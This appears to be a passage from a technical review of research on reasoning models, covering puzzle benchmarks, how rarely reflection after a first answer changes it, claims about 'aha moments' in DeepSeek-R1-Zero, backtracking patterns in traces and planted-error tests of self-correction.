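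The maze results show another limit of checking moves. The most common error, on 14 to 21 mazes per model, was a path that reached the goal but was longer than necessary. Such a path never crosses a wall, so a checker that tested only for illegal moves would accept every step. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30, an error that may have little to do with finding a path.

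### How much guessing does a hard Sudoku need?

The creators of Sudoku-Extreme chose hard puzzles by counting how often a solver program had to backtrack, and *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* describes such tasks as demanding "extensive search and backtracking". But how much a solver has to guess on a puzzle depends on how good it is at deduction.

Suppose a solver keeps a list of the digits still possible in each blank cell. A sound deduction removes a digit only if no solution has it there. Davis and colleagues define the strongest deduction of this kind, which amounts to the following rule:

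```
Keep digit d in cell c only if at least one solution
that fits all the current lists has d in c.
```

If the puzzle has exactly one solution, applying this rule once leaves one digit in every cell, so no guess is needed. But applying it is as hard as solving the puzzle, so practical solvers use weaker rules. They fill a cell when only one digit is possible there, or place a digit when only one cell in a row, column or block can take it. When no such rule applies, the solver has to guess or use a cleverer deduction.

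Davis and colleagues built a solver, a neural network with 800,000 parameters, that alternates learned deductions with guesses. Its first round of deduction completed 2.5% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 1,000 training steps and 10.9% after 4,000. The solver still had to guess on about nine puzzles in ten after the longer training, but it needed far less trial and error on the same puzzles, with the median number of network runs per puzzle falling from 1,142 to 162.

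A simple solver has to guess on the Snowflake puzzles too. Davis and colleagues kept only those that the two basic rules alone could not solve, and a solver limited to those rules needed a median of three guesses. The newest models solve nearly all of them in a few thousand tokens. The models may be guessing and backtracking when wrong, or finding deductions that the simple solver lacks. Either way, of the puzzles that need a search, only those that need a short one have become easy for them.

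Some working does seem necessary. Davis and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to write the finished grid at once, with no reasoning trace. It solved none of the 256 test puzzles. Versions trained the same way on easier grids got 98.6% right when one cell was blank, but 8.7% with 32 random blanks.

Sudoku-Bench, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tests deduction with 100 puzzles, many with unusual extra rules, that call for insight more than a long search. In the first results on Sakana AI's *sudoku bench* page, which are now out of date, o3 was the only model to solve any of the puzzles, with a success rate of about 5%.

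### Testing the parts of a search separately

FineReason tests whether a model can judge if a position is still solvable separately from whether it can choose the next move. In the 4×4 Sudoku with the wrong 2 in the corner, the correct answers are that the puzzle cannot be solved from there and that the next move is to remove the 2. A rules engine would not help with either question, because the board is still legal. But the benchmark prompts the model to judge the position, so a good score would not show that the model does so unprompted.

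Davis and colleagues' solver shows how much both abilities can matter. One part of its network estimates whether the current grid has become impossible to solve. Without that part, the solver returned wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles. The full solver gave no wrong answers in 30,720 attempts and left 18 unfinished.

They also varied what the solver did at a dead end. Starting the puzzle again gave 99.9% accuracy. Undoing only the latest guess gave 79.5%, because the solver could make the same guess again. Removing the rejected digit from the list raised this to 99.0%. The network is not a language model, and it runs 64 attempts at once, so these percentages would not apply to a reasoning trace. Still, Llama-3.1-70B had a similar problem in LR²Bench when it kept repeating the same sentences about a runner's times.

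For long chains of steps such as LongCoT's, a simple formula can separate making mistakes from repairing them. Suppose a problem has n steps, and a model makes a mistake on a fraction e of them but catches and repairs a fraction c of those mistakes. If the steps are independent, then

P(all steps end up right) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

On a 50-step problem, a model that makes a mistake on 4% of steps and repairs half of those mistakes has about a 36% chance of success. A model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs none has the same chance, so the two would score the same even though only the first corrects itself.

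## "First Try Matters": how often reflection changes an answer already reached

A puzzle score does not measure how many mistakes a model repaired, but researchers can look for repairs in the traces of open-weight models. A reasoning model often reaches an answer well before it stops writing, then checks it, restates it or tries another method. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the first answer in each trace with those that followed. They found that later text rarely changes the answer, though their data also show that it corrects a fair share of wrong answers on easier problems.

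### Finding the answers inside a trace

Kang and colleagues collected traces from eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. Each model worked on five sets of mathematics problems. It wrote 32 traces for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, four for each of 83 problems from the AMC, an easier competition, and one for each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench and 500 from Math500. AIME problems account for 56% of each model's 3,427 traces.

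Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then extracted the candidate answers from each trace. A line contains a candidate if it answers the whole question or gives a value from which the answer follows in one trivial step. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of N, a line that states that N is 123,456 yields the candidate 456. The extracting model didn't have to solve the problem or judge the answers. A rule-based program marked each candidate right or wrong.

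Four people checked 426 candidate answers from 100 traces. They accepted about 94%, both on whether the line contained a candidate and on whether the extracted value had the right form. But they saw only lines the extracting model had picked out, so the check doesn't show how many candidates the model missed. If the model missed an early wrong answer, a later change to the right one would not be counted as a correction. Kang and colleagues did try a different extracting model and different instructions, and the first candidate appeared at similar points in the traces each time.

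### Five kinds of transition

In this study a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. Kang and colleagues sort reflections by what happens to the answer:

| First of the two answers | Next answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
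| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective.

The extraction rules partly explain these figures, because they require the extracting model to record an answer again each time the trace repeats it. If a model writes that the sum is 38 and puts 38 in a box on the next line, the pair counts as a confirmatory reflection, even though the model checked nothing in between.

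Restatements also lower the share of reflections that are corrective. Suppose the right answer is 18, and a trace gives 15 once and then 18 six times. The model corrected its mistake, but only one of the six reflections is corrective. Qwen3-8B averaged almost seven candidates per trace on Math500, so even if it had corrected every wrong first answer, the corrective share would have been small.

### How many wrong answers did the models repair?

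Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (Their detailed token counts give a slightly lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

A gain of two or three points is more significant than it sounds because most traces had nothing to correct. Suppose 70 of 100 first answers are right and 72 of the final answers are right. If the model changed no right answers to wrong ones, it corrected 2 of the 30 wrong answers, or about 7%. If it changed three right answers to wrong ones, it must have corrected five wrong answers, or about 17%, to reach 72.

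The table applies this calculation to Qwen3-8B. The fourth column divides the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong. The result is the lowest possible repair rate, because any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones reduce the gain.

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong answers repaired | Share of tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
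| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 26% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 23% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 34% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 31% |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 48% |
| Average accuracy and tokens | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |

Averaged across the five sets, the eight models' net repair rates ranged from 7% to 19%. The rate was 29% to 67% on Math500, but on AIME 2024 it never exceeded 9%, and one small model finished with fewer right answers than it started with.

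Some difference of this kind is to be expected, because a wrong answer to an easy problem is often a slip that the model can catch by checking, while a wrong answer to a hard problem may come from a method it cannot improve on. But part of the difference may come from the scoring. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas Math500 and Olympiad Bench often ask for expressions or several values. If the first candidate was incomplete, or the extracting model copied it badly, it would count as wrong, and a properly written final answer would then look like a correction. With around 6% of extractions faulty, this could account for a good part of a five-point gain.

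Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, which they find counterintuitive. Qwen3-8B did restate its answers more often on the easier Math500, producing 6.9 candidates per trace compared with 3.7 on AIME 2025. But all eight models wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME 2025, so they didn't spend more effort on the easier problems.

Models may have an answer available before they write one down. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks, obtaining a trial answer at each step. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that this extra reasoning occurs partly because models immediately guess the answer, and when their reasoning leads to a different one, the conflict tends to trigger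 excessive reflection.

### Reflection before the first answer

The main limitation of the candidate-answer method is that it ignores reflection before the first complete answer. A model may make an assumption, reach a contradiction and backtrack several times before it has any answer, and Kang and colleagues count all of that as forward reasoning. A correct first answer can therefore be the product of reflection. QwQ-32B-Preview's correction in the 4×4 Sudoku came long before it had a full grid, so this method would miss it. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,000 tokens before its first candidate answer, which is long enough for many abandoned attempts.

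Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined the whole trace. They split traces from four open-weight models on four mathematics datasets into lines, and had GPT-5 mark a line as reflective if it explicitly evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning. Reflective lines often made up a third or more of the trace. GPT-5 then divided them into rethinks, which propose or compare approaches, and rechecks, which test an earlier result. About 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective lines were rechecks, and GPT-5 classed 85% to 95% of the rechecks as confirmatory.

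A human expert also labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective rechecks, so about 11% of the rechecks corrected something. Kang and colleagues report a much lower figure of 2%, but the two percentages have different denominators, and correcting an intermediate result need not change the final answer.

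GPT-5 was also instructed to label a recheck "confirmatory" whether it confirmed a correct result, missed a real error or introduced a new one, so the 85% to 95% includes failed checks as well as unnecessary ones. The rate seems to depend heavily on the material. Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and gave GPT-5 different instructions for judging them. It judged roughly 30% necessary, meaning that they had found or corrected an error.

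### Training on more reflection

Models improve when they train on long traces full of reflection, which is odd if reflection after the first answer adds so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conventional models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

Kang and colleagues started with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and gave it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cutting it at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. At each cut they added the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model that had written the trace then wrote its final response. This produced six training sets, one for each cutting point, which they reduced to 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, and the set cut at the sixth covered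 3,405.

The models trained on the longest traces did better than those trained on the shortest, despite training on half as many problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the average gain was 4.05 points. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points and later reflection 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens after the first answer. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the total gain was similar, at 3.8 points, but later reflection contributed 1.15 points, or nearly a third.

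Kang and colleagues suggest that models learn several ways to solve each problem from the longer traces, and that this helps them with new problems, but they did not test this explanation directly. After training, the models wrote about as much before giving their first answer as they had previously, so the improvement did not come from working longer on that answer.

However, the experiment gave the models little opportunity to learn to correct wrong answers. According to the paper, all six sets, including the one cut at the first candidate answer, contained only traces that reached correct answers. If so, the first answers were already right, and the extra passages mostly showed a model confirming them.

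In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace with at least one correction and another whose candidate answers were all correct. They built five training sets, which used the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. The mix had no consistent effect on accuracy, which varied by at most 1.7 points for either model. It also didn't affect the chance that a correct candidate would follow a wrong one, which stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. A trace with one correction may still contain many confirmations, so even the 100% set might have taught the models little about correcting errors.

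In two MiroMind-M1 models, the gains from reinforcement learning also came mostly from better first answers. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later reflection, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. These figures again don't measure how much the models had improved at catching mistakes before they reached the first answer.

### Cutting reflection short

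Kang and colleagues also used their findings to save computation. They trained one small classifier to recognise candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and another to predict from the problem alone whether a trace was likely to contain a correction. They then stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, or at the third if the second classifier predicted a correction.

This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%, making wrong answers about a fifth more common. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5 points. Stopping at the first candidate on every problem saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added in the earlier comparison.

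Long and colleagues suppressed only the rechecks and let the model reason to the end. When a classifier detected the start of a recheck, they inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every recheck shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 11.4% and lowered its average accuracy by 1.4 points. Two other models lost 1.7 and 2.5 points. The rechecks therefore helped somewhat, even if most of them confirmed what the model already had.

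They then tried to suppress only the unnecessary rechecks. For each new recheck, the system looked up the 30 most similar cases among the 10,000 it had stored, and intervened only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Qwen3-8B's traces were 8.6% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 0.5 points. Of the other two models, one gained 0.6 points and the other lost 0.9. Accuracy changes this small could be chance, but they suggest that a model can skip many of its checks with little loss of accuracy, provided that something other than the model selects which ones.

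Telling a model to stop checking does not always work. Weak wording such as "No need to check" sometimes led to repeated attempts, and models can still verify their work when researchers block words like "wait", as Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng found in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026).

### Do later attempts spoil right answers?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), arguing that later solutions often do harm. They compared the first solution in each trace with later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report that later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of cases, and a wrong answer into a right one in only 0.9% to 7.1%.

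These percentages exclude cases in which the first and later solutions were both right, so they overstate how often a right answer becomes wrong. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the reported figures are 15.5% right to wrong, 5.4% wrong to right and 79.1% wrong throughout. Suppose that both solutions were right in 60 of 100 traces. The percentages would then apply to the other 40, of which about six went from right to wrong, two went from wrong to right and 32 stayed wrong. The model would have changed 6 of 66 right first answers to wrong ones, or 9%, and corrected 2 of 34 wrong first answers, or 6%.

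That would still be a net loss, whereas Kang and colleagues found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same exam. Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues also casts doubt on whether later solutions do harm. They stopped traces early, once repeated requests for an answer kept producing the same one. Across seven models and five benchmarks, this used 30% to 64% fewer tokens and never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. If later solutions spoiled more answers than they repaired, removing them should have raised the scores. The paper reports three runs of 30 problems on AIME, which can only produce differences in steps of 1.1 points, so those figures may be unreliable, but the larger benchmarks show the same pattern. Most of the later text seems to have been redundant rather than harmful.

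The same paper offers evidence on why later reflection corrects so little. Jiang and colleagues used language models to find the errors in a trace and link each one to the earlier error that caused it. An error with no earlier cause is the root of a tree, and the trees in a trace make up the "forest". When the researchers corrected a later error but not its cause, the cause produced a new error within 15 steps 84% of the time. Correcting the root of a tree reduced the number of errors in that tree by 58%. Rechecking may therefore achieve little if it corrects a wrong number but not the wrong assumption behind it.

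"First Try Matters" also tests how Qwen3-8B responds to inserted hints that something early in its trace was wrong. The model corrected the error 67.1% of the time when the hint came during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time when it came during later solutions. In 64.2% of those later cases, it changed the wording but kept using the faulty reasoning. The later hints were further from the error and came after the model had reached an answer, so it is hard to say which made correction less likely.

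Jiang and colleagues also took solutions that had ended correctly, cut them at various points and had Qwen3-8B rewrite the rest 100 times. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time for first solutions and 18.2% of the time for later ones. However, the two groups covered different problems. The second group included only problems the model had attempted more than once, and its first attempt could have been wrong, so they were probably harder.

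*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) found many more lost answers by making the model answer after every line of its trace. Qwen3 gave the right answer at some point on 91.7% of the AIME 2025 problems tested but finished with it on only 58.3%, so it lost the right answer on a third of the problems. Many of these answers may have been guesses that the model would not have offered unprompted, and traces averaging more than 370 lines gave it many chances to guess right. A model also can't use these moments to improve its final answer without knowing which answer is right. On problems with images, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

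## The "aha moment": do changes of direction in a trace improve accuracy?

Comparing candidate answers can't show whether a change of approach helped a model reach its first answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported such a change in R1-Zero and called it an "aha moment".

### DeepSeek's example

In *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and got x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-evaluate its working. DeepSeek's researchers saw this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its approach without being taught to. Their prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, and they deliberately didn't mention reflection.

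The printed part of the trace contains no new idea. After the remark, the model repeats its earlier steps, squaring both sides of the original equation and proposing to square a second time. Its earlier equation was correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and the only root that fits the original problem is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which is the answer. DeepSeek did not print the rest of the trace, so readers can't tell whether the model reached it.

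A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September, with word counts covering all of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. But the limit on response length doubled at about the same point, which left room for more uses of any word. The researchers toned down their humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

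Other researchers soon questioned whether the behaviour was new. Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported aha moments in much smaller models. On February 7, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied in *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* that base models show the same patterns of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. They described some of it as "superficial self-reflection". Their follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), reports aha moments in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning could still have made such moments more frequent or more useful.

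Reflection can also introduce errors. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a similar method and often saw what it calls an "oops moment", in which the model reaches a correct result, reflects needlessly and changes it.

### A million traces from small models

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether changes of direction go with better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, separately on three kinds of problem:

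- Cryptic crossword clues, in which wordplay spells out the answer. In "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)", "at home" gives IN and "fish" gives SOLE, which makes INSOLE.
- Mathematics problems, with Math500 as the test.
- Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player moves vehicles aside so that one car can leave a crowded grid.

They also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics only. The training method was the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

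A copy of the model, called a checkpoint, was saved every 50 training steps. Each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. For the smallest model, 20 checkpoints together made 640 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, 500 Rush Hour boards and 130 crossword clues, for a total of 723,200 traces. The two larger models added 320,000.

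This training was much lighter than R1-Zero's. It lasted at most 1,000 steps, with a limit of 750 tokens per response in mathematics, and it raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that changes of direction did not become more frequent with training. This result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account, because R1-Zero hardly wrote "wait" in its first 4,000 steps either.

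### What counted as a shift

GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a reasoning shift only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and a material revision, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier result. A program first searched the traces for cues. Traces without a cue counted as having no shift, as did those for which GPT-4o's label was uncertain. By this definition, 6.3% of all traces contained a shift.

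Because the count requires a cue word, it excludes silent changes of method. These may be uncommon in such short traces, since a human check of 100 responses without cue words found no shifts.

Six volunteers also labelled 20 traces, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority on 18. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the majority label, but averaged only 0.42 between pairs of people. People evidently disagree about what counts as a shift, and 20 traces is a small sample for checking the reliability of a million labels.

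One trace from the survey asks how many values a can take if a is less than b, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model omitted 7 from the prime factors of 210 and got 210 for both numbers. It rejected this result because it contradicted a < b, tried other combinations and concluded that there were infinitely many values. The right answer is eight. GPT-4o labelled this a shift. The final answer was wrong, but the model had already made a mistake before the shift, and it was right to reject its first result.

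### The three-part definition of an "aha" event

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for something much narrower. It applies to a problem and a checkpoint k, and has three conditions:

```
1. At every earlier checkpoint:
   accuracy on the problem < δ₁
2. At every earlier checkpoint:
   share of traces with a shift < δ₂
3. At checkpoint k:
   accuracy of shifted traces − accuracy of all traces > δ₃
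```

In other words, the model used to fail the problem and rarely changed course while solving it, but now it does better when it changes course. The thresholds are adjustable, and the first two were usually set to 1/8 or 1/4.

With eight traces per problem, a single trace can determine the measured gain. If only one trace contains a shift and it is also the only correct one, accuracy is 100% for shifted traces and 12.5% for all traces, a gain of 87.5 points. All five mathematics examples printed in the paper follow this pattern. In one, the model drops an approach that made the minimum of an expression infinite, uses a standard inequality instead and correctly answers 64. In another, it gets −40° for an angle, notes that an angle should be positive and answers 40.

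Even with loose thresholds, events were rare. In mathematics, at the highest temperature, the search found 92 events among 16,000 pairs of problem and checkpoint (0.6%). The true number may be lower, because at two other temperatures the listed events had a negative average gain, which the third condition should have excluded. But events were likely to be rare because the definition excludes any problem the model had already solved fairly often, so the count is weak evidence about whether ordinary shifts help.

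### How pooling exaggerates the harm

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, and traces without one were right 16.44% of the time. Changing course seems to cut the chance of success to less than a sixth. The breakdown by type of problem gives a different picture:

| | Traces | Share with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
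| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. Suppose that shifts had no effect at all, so that within each type of problem, shifted traces were right as often as the others. The accuracy of all shifted traces would then be

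0.829 × 0% + 0.153 × 32.7% + 0.018 × 9.6% ≈ 5.2%

This is already 11 points below the 16.44% for unshifted traces, so most of the 14-point gap comes from the mix of problems. Pooling also hides differences between domains. The raw gap is larger in mathematics, at 18 points, while in crosswords the shifted traces are more accurate.

However, the crossword result is weak evidence that shifts help. The crossword prompt includes an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check fails, and a worked example in which the solver rejects one reading of the shoe-liner clue and then finds INSOLE. The same clue is in the test, and one of the printed "aha" traces copies the worked example almost word for word.

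The advantage also disappears at the highest temperature, 0.7, where shifted crossword traces did 4.5 points worse than the others. It was largest at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Its eight attempts at a clue should then be nearly identical, so the 72 or so correct shifted traces at that setting could represent as few as nine different solutions.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

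Some mathematics problems are also harder than others, and models may change course more often on those. To allow for this, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fitted a logistic regression that gives every problem its own baseline:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline for the problem + b × temperature + c × shift

"Shift" is 1 if the trace contains a shift and 0 otherwise, so c compares attempts with and without a shift on the same problem. The table converts c into percentage points.

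| | Raw difference | Difference within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Holding the problem fixed removes more than half of each gap in mathematics and makes the crossword advantage statistically insignificant. The remaining mathematics gaps are too large to be due to chance.

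These results still don't show that changing course causes wrong answers, because a model has more reason to change course when an attempt is already going badly. A fair test would take attempts that had reached the same contradiction and compare those that changed course with those that carried on. The 750-token limit may also lower accuracy for attempts that change course, since a model that starts again can run out of tokens before it answers.

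d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also checked whether shifts help when a model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

In mathematics, traces with shifts did 7.4 points worse than those without among the most uncertain fifth of traces, and 22.9 points worse among the rest. Shifts were therefore associated with failure in both groups, but less strongly when the model was uncertain. The paper concludes that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the more uncertain mathematics traces contained fewer shifts.

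### The figures for DeepSeek-R1

The paper gives R1's shift rate on Math500 as 4.96% in the main table but as 0% to 0.25% in the text. A table in the appendix confirms the higher figure. It lists between 188 and 207 shifted traces out of 4,000 at each temperature, and the rates at the four temperatures used in the main table average 4.96%. The low range may be left over from an earlier round of labelling. A similar mismatch affects the smallest model, whose shift rate in mathematics at temperature 0.7 is 2.2% in one table and 0.3% in another.

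R1 was right in 20% of shifted traces and 54% of the others. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 97.3% on the same 500 problems, so something in the set-up must have lowered the model's accuracy, probably the length limit. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768. GPT-4o, which normally writes much less, lost far less accuracy. The judge was also given only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed anything R1 reconsidered later. For these reasons, the figures are weak evidence of how R1 behaves in normal use.

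### Prompting a second pass

In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had the models answer every problem a second time, after adding the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. These two rates were almost the same, at 23% of the initially wrong answers and 23% of the initially right ones, so accuracy rose because the model had more wrong answers to begin with.

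A fresh attempt without any cue would also change many answers, but it would not raise average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails and then succeeds with probability (1 − p) × p, and succeeds and then fails with the same probability. Repaired and spoiled answers would roughly balance, so the surplus of 27,000 repairs means the second pass was more accurate than the first.

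The experiment had no control without the cue, so it is unclear why the second attempt was better. The paper does not make clear whether the model could see its first attempt. If it could, the extra working might have helped under any wording. If it could not, the gain might come from "step by step", since similar phrases were already known to raise scores. The cue also hints at a mistake, as "Wait," did when Essential AI added it to faulty working. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried three other wordings, but all suggested that the first attempt was wrong. A neutral request for a second answer would have helped to separate these explanations.

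The gain also varied across models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 6.0 points, but Llama-3.1-8B fell by 4.2 points, with 27,106 wrong answers becoming right and 36,439 right answers becoming wrong. On crosswords, the smallest model gained only 0.45 points.

The paper recommends reserving second passes for uncertain answers. In mathematics, a second pass raised the smallest model's accuracy by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of its traces and by 5.8 points on the rest. But uncertain traces were wrong more often, so there was more room for improvement. After d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy, their measure of uncertainty, had no clear relation to success on the second pass. The relation was strong in a smaller run with the final checkpoint, so it remains unsettled whether uncertainty should trigger a second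 pass.

### Isolated backtracks and late clusters

A single yes-or-no label does not distinguish a trace with one useful correction from one that keeps changing direction. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examines when backtracks occur and how closely they follow one another. It uses 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracked. Two backtracks belonged to the same burst if they began within 500 words of each other.

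The table shows the results for the 2024 exam, counting lines that scored at least 50. Bursts here contain two or more backtracks.

| | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 80% | 99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| Average number of bursts | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Share of backtracks inside bursts | 50% | 80% |
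| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |

Backtracking is therefore normal in successful traces of this length, and it tends to start earlier than in failed ones. The rate is higher than the 6.3% shift rate in the small models because the definition is looser and the traces are far longer.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success, while late clusters of repairs are a sign of trouble. Length explains much of the difference in the number of bursts. Dividing the median length by the average number of bursts gives roughly one burst per 4,800 words in right traces and one per 3,700 in wrong ones, and the two rates were almost equal on the 2025 exam. The comparison also pools easy and hard problems, which have different shares of wrong traces.

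The position of the backtracks is better evidence, because dividing each trace into twentieths adjusts for its length. But it doesn't show that late backtracking causes failure. A model that has found the answer will usually spend the end of its trace confirming it, while a model that hasn't may still be searching.

A burst of backtracks can also be a single correction. In the paper's example, a problem about divisibility by the square of a prime, the model writes that an equation has no solution, then cites a theorem that guarantees one and attributes the contradiction to a mistake in an earlier expansion. This check is sensible, although the trace goes on to give 134 instead of 110. The reasoning takes four lines, so it counts as a burst of four backtracks.

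Similar differences appeared in ten other combinations of model and dataset, though they were small on graduate-level science questions. No humans checked the backtracking scores, and the models that labelled their own traces used the scale differently.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi then tried to use bursts and other early signs of backtracking to identify failing traces before they finished. After 2,000 words, their method discarded 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 ones. The remaining traces were right 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for the full set, so discarding the same number at random would have worked about as well. After 5,000 words, the traces it kept were less accurate than the full set. After 12,000 words, their accuracy rose to 79.4% and 69.3%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words gave 80.6% and 71.7%.

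## Planted errors: does a model catch a mistake in its own working?

If a trace contains no corrections, the model may have missed its mistakes or made none. Finding out which normally means checking every step. Researchers can avoid this by planting a mistake in the working and letting the model continue from there. They then know where the mistake is, and they can give the same one to many models. Tsui (2025) used this method in *Self-Correction Bench*, revised in 2026, to test whether models leave mistakes in place because they lack the knowledge to correct them or because they fail to use it.

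### The same mistake in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that separate the user's text from its own. Tsui put each mistake either in the user's message, for the model to answer, or at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted text is "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer is 2 when this text was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the mistake when the text was in its own reply.

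The benchmark has three sets of problems:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The planted answer is off by one or names the wrong one of two numbers.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 wrote one mistake into each solution, and a second model checked that it led to a wrong answer.
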